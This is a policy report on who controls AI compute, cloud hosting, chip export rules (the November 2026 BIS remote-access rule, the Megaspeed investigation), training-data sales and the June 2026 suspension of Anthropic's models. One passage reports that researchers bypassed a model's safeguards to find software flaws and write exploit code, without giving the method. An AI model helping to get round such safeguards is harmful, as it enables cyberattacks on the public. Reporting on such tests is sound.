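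Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of American and European banks founded it in 1973, and by 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT is based near Brussels, so the United States needed European agreement to use it fully. With that agreement, it could both obtain SWIFT's records and cut off another country's banks. In 2019 the United States could also make internet companies hand over information, but Farrell and Newman found that it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out of the internet.

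### Is the cloud like SWIFT?

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, apply the theory to cloud computing. They treat the company as the hub, rather than a place, because the US government can reach Amazon's data centres in many countries through Amazon itself. They illustrate what a cut-off might do with an accidental outage at an Amazon data centre in Virginia in December 2021, which stopped banking apps, warehouses and security cameras. They consider a complete and lasting loss of cloud access very unlikely.

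The comparison with SWIFT is weakest on the chokepoint effect. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, so it gains nothing by switching to a better system on its own. A hospital gains little when other hospitals rent from the same cloud company, and it can switch without them. Cloud companies are large mainly because big data centres are cheaper to run. Renting computing power therefore partly resembles the ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers that Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory. Losing a cloud provider does the most damage before the customer has moved to another, whereas a bank that loses SWIFT has no equally good alternative.

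The panopticon effect may be stronger in the cloud than in SWIFT, because SWIFT handles messages about payments, while a cloud company may store all of a customer's records for years.

The US government also has better tools for cutting off AI services than Farrell and Newman found it had for the internet, so for AI hosting it has both the hubs and the institutions. According to Rhodium Group, export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users in 2026, days after its launch. In November, BIS restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.

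### Territory, operator and chips

More than one government can have a legal claim on the same data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state claim authority over conduct on its own territory and over its own companies when they act abroad. If an American company operates a data centre in Jakarta or Madrid, Washington therefore has what the paper calls a "jurisdictional hook" into it. Whether Washington can control the data centre also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

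The chip vendor's government has power too. It can restrict sales of new chips and spare parts, but installed chips normally keep working. The vendor's nationality therefore affects how a data centre can grow more than whether it can keep running in the short term.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the same three researchers who studied the cloud as a hub, examines all three levels. It covers nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. The researchers counted "cloud regions", which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results.

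| Level | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Territory | 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips for training and nine had chips suited only to inference. |
| Operator | Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies. |
| Chip vendor | Most of the chips came from Nvidia. |

Of the 132 regions with AI chips, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

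These counts make the United States and China look more equal than they are, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity. The study also leaves out smaller cloud companies, so a country with no domestic operator in the data may still have some local capacity.

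### American and Chinese clouds abroad

Three American companies held 61% of the world cloud market from July to September. Amazon had 26% of the $167.7 billion total, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) puts Alibaba at 4%, and Huawei and Tencent at about 1% each.

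The three American leaders had 63% of the market a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their share has since fallen slightly, while Alibaba's has stayed the same. Several of the companies that gained share, including Oracle, SpaceX and Anthropic, are also American.

A cloud company's share of the world market is a poor measure of its influence abroad because it includes sales at home. Customers in the United States account for 44% of world spending, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, and Alibaba's 4% share includes its sales in China. The World Bank estimates that the United States provides about 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, although Chinese companies have been gaining customers.

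In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the availability zones of the three largest American and three largest Chinese cloud companies. An availability zone is roughly one to three large data centres with their own power and cooling. The Chinese companies owned 97 of the 316 zones outside the United States and mainland China. Richardson and colleagues collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024.

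| Measure | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| World cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 (three largest from each country) | 61% | About 6% |
| Availability zones in third countries, October 2023 | 219 (69%) | 97 (31%) |
| Projects outside the United States, by number | 18% | 8% |
| Projects outside the United States, by value | 48% | 5% |
| AI projects outside the United States, by value | 56% | 0% |

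Chinese companies own nearly a third of the zones in third countries, but the projects they operate account for only 5% of investment outside the United States, even though the investment figure includes projects inside China. Their sites abroad are probably smaller or cheaper on average. Missing data may explain part of the difference, since Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for 53% of projects and say records on Chinese projects are especially incomplete. Investment is still the better guide to AI, which needs a lot of expensive hardware.

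A small share of the world market can still mean a strong position in one country. In the 2023 count, every zone in Malaysia and Thailand belonged to a Chinese company, while every zone in Taiwan and Switzerland belonged to an American one. Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese firms were the only identified operators of data-centre investment in eight countries, and American firms in 26. The Chinese operators were concentrated in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh.

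### What a host can do to its customers

A cloud host can suspend a customer over an unpaid bill, a breach of contract or a government order, and any AI application the customer runs there stops immediately. A customer that uses an open-weight model can restart elsewhere if it has kept its own copies of the model and its data, but if the only copies are in the suspended account, it may have to negotiate to get them back.

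A host may also have to give its customers' data to a government. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the data is stored. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also name Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which is particularly relevant to foreign customers because it covers intelligence collection aimed at foreigners abroad and does not require a separate warrant for each person.

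China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies seek data for national security or criminal investigations. Lehdonvirta and colleagues are cautious about how far Chinese law reaches, saying only that observers think the intelligence law has effects comparable to those of the American statutes. A foreign ministry choosing between Amazon and Alibaba should probably assume that either company could be forced to comply with a government order.

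Hosts also decide which models to offer. Amazon's Bedrock service offers a catalogue of ready-to-use models from several developers, including DeepSeek. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) counts at least 16 inference providers based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model. If Amazon removed it, a customer could switch to another provider, or rent machines and install the weights itself. A catalogue therefore has more influence on customers who want a ready-to-use model than on those with their own engineers. Developers have some power over hosts too. Moonshot requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms if they serve Kimi K3.

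A host's power over prices depends on how much it would cost the customer to leave. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on hosting, and moving its data and software would cost $300,000. If the customer plans three years ahead, the host can charge up to 10% more than its rivals before the customer would save money by moving. The host can charge even more if chips are scarce and its rivals have no spare capacity.

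### A ministry with a Chinese model and an American host

Suppose a third country's health ministry uses Alibaba's Qwen to summarise patients' records. It has downloaded the weights and runs them on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre in the country's capital.

Washington has the most power to interrupt the service. It could impose sanctions that oblige Amazon to stop serving the ministry, or use the CLOUD Act to demand the stored records. It could also refuse to license more Nvidia chips for the data centre, though the existing chips would keep working. More broadly, it could forbid American hosts to run Chinese models for anyone. BIS's November rule did not go that far, and Bresnick points out that American data centres still serve Chinese models to users around the world. Acting against Amazon would not erase the ministry's own copy of Qwen.

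Beijing can do much less. It can put pressure on Alibaba, but Alibaba does not have the patients' records or the machines, and it cannot turn off a downloaded model. Beijing could discourage Alibaba from releasing the next version openly, which would leave the ministry with an ageing model. It could also influence how Alibaba trains its models, including what they will say about Chinese politics. This may matter little for summaries of patients' records, but it would matter more in a school.

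If the ministry used Qwen through Alibaba's own cloud service instead, Alibaba would hold the data and could suspend the account. Beijing would have roughly the same powers as Washington has in the first case, except control over the supply of Nvidia chips. The host's nationality therefore matters more than the model's for access to data and continuity of service.

The ministry's government has authority over the building and the people who work there. It can forbid Amazon from sending health records abroad and require it to give notice before suspending service. These rules might force Amazon to break one country's law to obey the other's. In an emergency the government could seize the building, but the machines might be of little use without Amazon's software and engineers.

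The ministry can prepare for a dispute by keeping the model weights and a current backup of its records outside Amazon's control, and by regularly testing the application on another host. It could also buy its own machines if a small version of Qwen is good enough for its summaries.

### What limits a host's power?

Encryption can stop a host from reading stored records. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats control of the encryption keys as crucial for the data's owner to keep legal and operational control. If the ministry alone holds the keys, Amazon can hand over only unreadable files in response to a legal demand. But a model normally needs readable text to produce a summary, so somebody has to decrypt the record on Amazon's machines. Some newer chips can shield data from the host while they process it, but the ministry then has to trust the chip's designer, which here is also American.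 Encryption also doesn't prevent Amazon from suspending the service.

Competition between hosts limits what each can charge, but it gives customers less protection from the hosts' governments. If the ministry moves from Amazon to Microsoft, it escapes Amazon's prices, but its host is still subject to orders from Washington. Moving to Huawei's cloud would give Beijing that power instead. A European host such as OVHcloud is a third option, but it would probably still depend on Nvidia for new chips. The 16 providers that offer DeepSeek's model are therefore good evidence of competition, but weaker evidence that a customer could withstand an American order.

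A local operator gives the ministry's government more control. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many governments now insist on full operational control of the cloud services they use, and some on majority local ownership. American companies have responded by selling "sovereign clouds". CSIS describes three main types:

- a private cloud that the company installs in a government's own data centre
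- software controls on top of the company's ordinary public cloud
- a separate region that is physically and logically isolated from the rest of the company's network

The first and last of these make it harder for the parent company to interfere, particularly if local staff can run the system without contacting it. Software controls leave the ministry more dependent on the company that wrote them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase a country's domestic control but often rearrange its dependence. For example, a local operator may still need American software updates and chips. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global supply chains, so governments have to manage their dependence.

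A state that uses its cloud providers against foreigners also gives them a reason to leave. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that fear of American surveillance and cut-offs led some countries to seek other large providers, which mainly benefited Chinese companies. In their data from 37 countries and territories, those with a history of military disputes with the United States or China tended to host less of that power's cloud infrastructure, even after accounting for trade. The study looks at a single date, so it can't show that the disputes caused the difference, but the pattern is consistent with governments avoiding providers controlled by a state they fear.

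The same concern can lead a government to choose a foreign host. After Russia's attack in 2022, Ukraine moved its critical government registries to American clouds. This gave the US government possible leverage over those records, but Ukraine faced a more urgent risk in keeping them in data centres within range of Russian missiles.

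## How do US rules limit Chinese firms' renting of computing power abroad?

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American AI chips could rent them in countries such as Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also says that some of the earlier renting was already illegal, but several law firms question this.

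### Why renting was easier than buying

US export controls apply to goods, software and technical information. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data crosses the border. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power in this way fell outside its export rules. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

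The gap became important after the chip controls of October 2022. For example, CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* recounts that the Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. Alibaba would therefore need a licence to buy chips for its own data centre in Singapore. But The National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought the chips itself and rented them to Alibaba.

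Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. Chinese demand for rented computing power probably explains part of this, but import figures can't show who used the chips. Local and American customers rent computing power there too, and smugglers may have sent some chips on to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

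### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was designed to limit how much computing power each country could accumulate. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close US allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Each country in between, including India, Switzerland and Malaysia, received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year needed no licence.

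Large cloud companies could avoid the national caps by getting approval from BIS. According to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, approved companies could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put no more than 70,000 of them in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

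The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without this control, a Chinese company could have rented chips abroad, trained a powerful model on them and taken the weights home. The control also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology, so a company hosting the chips might have needed a licence to hand the weights over.

The caps would have kept the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and left fewer chips elsewhere for Chinese companies to rent or smuggle. BIS would not have had to identify every Chinese customer to achieve this. But the caps would also have restricted buyers who had no connection with China.

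The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected to the rule's complexity and called parts of it impractical. US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Critics feared that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei made too few chips for many of them to switch quickly, but a government planning years ahead could reasonably prefer a supplier that set no cap.

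BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Most of the requirements would have applied from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, the October 2023 controls stayed in force, and BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that Chinese companies located abroad still needed a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

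### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. Its main test is who a data centre's customers are, whereas the Diffusion Rule focused on the country the data centre was in. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that covered chips, or servers containing them, are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS will review applications case by case.

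A server maker that wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so the seller can't protect itself by not asking.

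A data centre can't avoid the threshold by splitting its Chinese customers' computing power between two connected buildings. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that it applies when a non-Chinese customer uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one.

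The rule still applies after delivery. If the Malaysian data centre has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but later gives Chinese customers access above the threshold, it must get a licence itself. Suppliers must warn buyers about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant volume" here, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reasonably expects it to include anything above 12 million TPP.

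Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to decide which shoes to show each customer. It would lose the exemption if it also used the chips to write product descriptions, because the definition excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

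A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unacceptable and can add more countries. When it reviews a licence application, it will consider how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to another article in The National Law Review (2026). Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

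This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage. Microsoft, unlike a Malaysian competitor, can receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a country licence. But Microsoft must still follow the limit on Chinese customers, which applies to American operators abroad too, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule is meant to limit Chinese access to computing power, but it does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips have never left the country. This is a large omission, since a Chinese company could still rent American chips in Virginia without breaking the rule, although other restrictions might apply.

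### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s without crossing it. The National Law Review gives the equivalents for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
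|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. The comparison isn't exact, because the Diffusion Rule's figure concerned purchases by any customer, while the new threshold concerns only access for companies from the listed countries.

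Chips at the threshold of 12 million TPP have too little computing power to train a leading model. With the 16-bit numbers developers often use for training, they can perform at most 750,000 trillion operations a second. If they achieve 40% of that in practice, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. At that rate, they would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control closed models.

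A cluster of this size can still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections between chips. With 758 chips, that would take about five months. The reported figure excludes the computing power used for DeepSeek's earlier experiments. Adapting an existing open-weight model takes far less computing power.

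The same cluster can serve many users. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that an average of about 1,814 H800s had produced 168 billion output tokens in a day for its V3 and R1 models. At that rate, 758 chips would produce about 70 billion tokens a day, enough for 140 million answers of 500 tokens each. Larger models and longer reasoning would reduce this number considerably, but a Chinese company could probably still serve a sizeable foreign market without any of its hosts needing a licence under this part of the rule.

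A Chinese firm might also rent clusters just below the threshold from several unrelated hosts. This would work badly for training, which needs fast connections between chips, but well for answering separate requests. It is not entirely clear from the rule whether the hosts become "linked data centres" when a customer distributes its own traffic among them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

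### Does BIS have authority over a computing service?

BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal position is strongest for new chips, because export rules have long restricted what foreign buyers may do with sensitive goods. BIS can argue that it is regulating the export of a chip for a particular use, even if that use is providing a service to someone else.

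The argument also has some support when the chips are already abroad. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. A data centre that starts renting its chips to Chinese companies arguably changes the chips' end use. But if it has served the same Chinese customer since before the rule, there has been no such change. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licences for these data centres would lift.

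BIS's past advice is the main evidence that existing export control law does not cover renting out computing power. BIS had told companies that a provider of computing capacity was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. BIS can change its interpretation, but a court may ask why the same law now covers something the agency had long treated as outside it.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law when BIS issued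 its rule, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

WilmerHale points out that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. This weakens BIS's position but doesn't defeat it, because an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has. If a court rejects applying the rule to services, the licence requirement for the five countries could well survive, since it concerns ordinary shipments of chips.

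### Was some of the renting already illegal?

BIS says its October 2023 controls already covered some rented computing power. In its reading, an exporter sent chips "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or rented more than half of the data centre's total computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that violated these controls to submit a "voluntary self disclosure".

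The old test, as BIS now reads it, depends on the Chinese company's share of the data centre, while the new one depends on the amount of computing power, so a data centre can meet one without meeting the other. The examples below assume one Chinese tenant and H100 chips.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to the Chinese company | Which test does it meet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 (40%, 6.3 million TPP) | Neither |
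| 1,000 | 600 (60%, 9.5 million TPP) | Old test only |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%, 15.8 million TPP) | New test only |
| 2,000 | 1,500 (75%, 23.7 million TPP) | Both |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reading makes good sense when a Chinese company pays an intermediary to buy chips on its behalf, but it is less convincing when a company simply rents computing power. The example in the bureau's older regulation is a Chinese cloud or data server provider located abroad, which would normally run the machines itself. The text doesn't mention a 50% test for companies that rent.

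BIS's guidance from May 2026 also makes its position harder to defend. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using advanced chips if they otherwise followed the export rules. BIS can point to that condition, but an operator could easily have taken the guidance as reassurance. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

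The claim can influence companies even if BIS never tests it in court. An operator that reports itself may be admitting to conduct that was legal at the time. If it stays silent, it risks an investigation and may find it harder to buy more chips.

### The Megaspeed case

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once a large Nvidia customer. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* describes a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments on 16 November 2026, the day BIS released the rule. Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 over signs of chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. US and Singaporean officials then inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads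 a criminal investigation, but the departments disclosed no charges in their statement.

*The New York Times* reported in October 2026 that US authorities had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), resigned in November after revelations about his relationship with her and returned two weeks later. China has called the spying claims "groundless", and Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

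On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to supply it, and officials usually refuse to grant one. The new entries also included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba with business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

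If Megaspeed sent chips to China, it broke controls that nobody disputes, and prosecutors wouldn't need to rely on the remote-access rule. If it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, a case based on those rentals may depend on BIS's contested reading of the 2023 rule.

The scandal probably increased political pressure for the new rule, which came out the week after Jensen Huang resigned. But the scandal can't explain the whole rule. BIS had been promising a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, the House had passed its bill in January, and Morrison Foerster says companies generally anticipated some of the changes.

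### Can BIS enforce the rule?

Megaspeed's network shows how difficult customer checks can be. Daily Sabah's *What to know about Megaspeed, blacklisted tech firm with opaque ties* describes an apparently deserted office in Singapore and a two-desk office in Bangkok. MSFusion, another blacklisted company, shares a director with Megaspeed but belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company and denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed. A chip seller that looked only at shareholders might not connect the two. The rule also covers control, but a seller may struggle to find out who controls a private company in another country.

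The recommender exemption will be even harder to check. An operator that rents out whole machines may not know what its customers run on them, and a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a chatbot. The operator would have to monitor the work or trust the customer.

BIS's main advantage is that data centres need its permission for future purchases. An operator that wants Nvidia's next chips has a good reason to answer a supplier's questions. Blacklisting can also cut off spare parts and software updates. These threats are weaker against a company that expects to close before it needs new equipment. They also do little to stop smuggling. Malaysian customs intercepted at least five illegal shipments of high-end chips in 2026, and the number that got through is unknown.

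Political priorities will affect enforcement too. Outlook India says Megaspeed and the companies listed with it were the first additions to the blacklist since October 2025. In June the administration had decided against adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, amid efforts to avoid tension with Beijing. Because BIS reviews remote-access licences case by case, it could approve many of them without changing the rule if the administration later wants better relations.

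BIS also has to administer a rule that other parts of the government wrote. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

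### Is renting worse than selling?

Renting gives the United States some advantages over selling chips to China, which BIS now permits in some cases. The chips stay outside China, and a host can suspend a tenant that breaks the rules. Chinese companies also keep relying on Nvidia's hardware and software. If they lose access to rented chips, they have more reason to use Huawei's, and data centres in Southeast Asia lose customers for their American chips.

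A host can't take back a model after the customer has trained it and downloaded the weights. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for training than for serving users, where the customer depends on the host every day. The rule treats the two uses alike, except for recommender systems. BIS could set separate limits after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027, but existing data centres would then have less than a month before their licence deadline.

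## Who can cut off access to a model or an algorithm?

Who can cut off access to a model depends mainly on who holds a copy of its weights. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for every customer within hours. A similar letter could not disable a copy of Qwen that a hospital has already downloaded, although Alibaba could withhold the next version. Other parties control access to other parts of the algorithm supply chain.

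| Link | Who can refuse or withdraw it | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data vendor or its government | Data already delivered |
| Closed model | The developer or its government | Past outputs |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, once the user has a copy | A working model |
| Hosting | The host or its government | Any backups stored elsewhere |
| Updates | The developer or the host | The old version |
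| Finished product | Its owner, an app store or the user's own government | Whatever data the user can export |

### Training data

American companies sell Chinese laboratories data made specifically to train AI, and US export policy has largely ignored the trade. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* cites industry estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American companies that sell to them.

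One of the most valuable products is a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated setting where a model practises a task and is scored on it. To improve a model's presentations, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants to write the scoring criteria. For coding, vendors buy companies' records of past bugs and fixes, give the model the faulty program, and check whether it finds the fix.

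ChinaTalk says Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI, which saves them from wasting scarce computing power on bad ones. American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product, but the vendor can still apply what it learned to a similar product for another customer.

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Dagher (2026) argues that the US government could stop these sales of training data under existing law. The Justice Department already restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China. Dagher wants it to write a similar rule listing the restricted kinds of training data and the laboratories that may not buy them. He expects enforcement to be manageable because each vendor has only a handful of well-known customers, whereas an AI company has millions of users.

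To avoid conflict with free-speech protections, Dagher would limit the rule to data supplied as a service to a customer's specification. Datasets open to the general public would stay legal. But Forbes BiH reports that vendors also sell the same off-the-shelf datasets to several buyers. These datasets are neither public nor made to order, and they let a Chinese laboratory buy the same training material as an American one. The rule would need to cover them to have much effect.

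A ban would cost some vendors far more than others. According to ChinaTalk, Mercor reportedly earned 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, while AfterQuery gets about half of its $100 million annual revenue there. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* argues that a split would raise costs for both countries because each supplies data services the other needs. That is plausible for routine labelling, but it doesn't address Dagher's concern about specialist data. Chinese laboratories would keep everything they had already bought, but these products lose value as models improve, so a ban on new sales could begin to matter fairly soon.

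### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a limited group access to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on cyber work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The law firm Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its older models kept working.

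In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, used it to find software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

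Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but outsiders had little information from the government to weigh against it because Commerce did not publish its letter. Four members of Congress, from both parties, asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

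A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did nothing for users of Fable. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic made three commitments, listed by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks and address them
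- to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models
- to report malicious activity

Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with additional safeguards. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions when the National Law Review described the episode later that month.

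Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The dispute may have influenced how Commerce acted, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI did so in June without a public fight over an order.

### Was the order legal?

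Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

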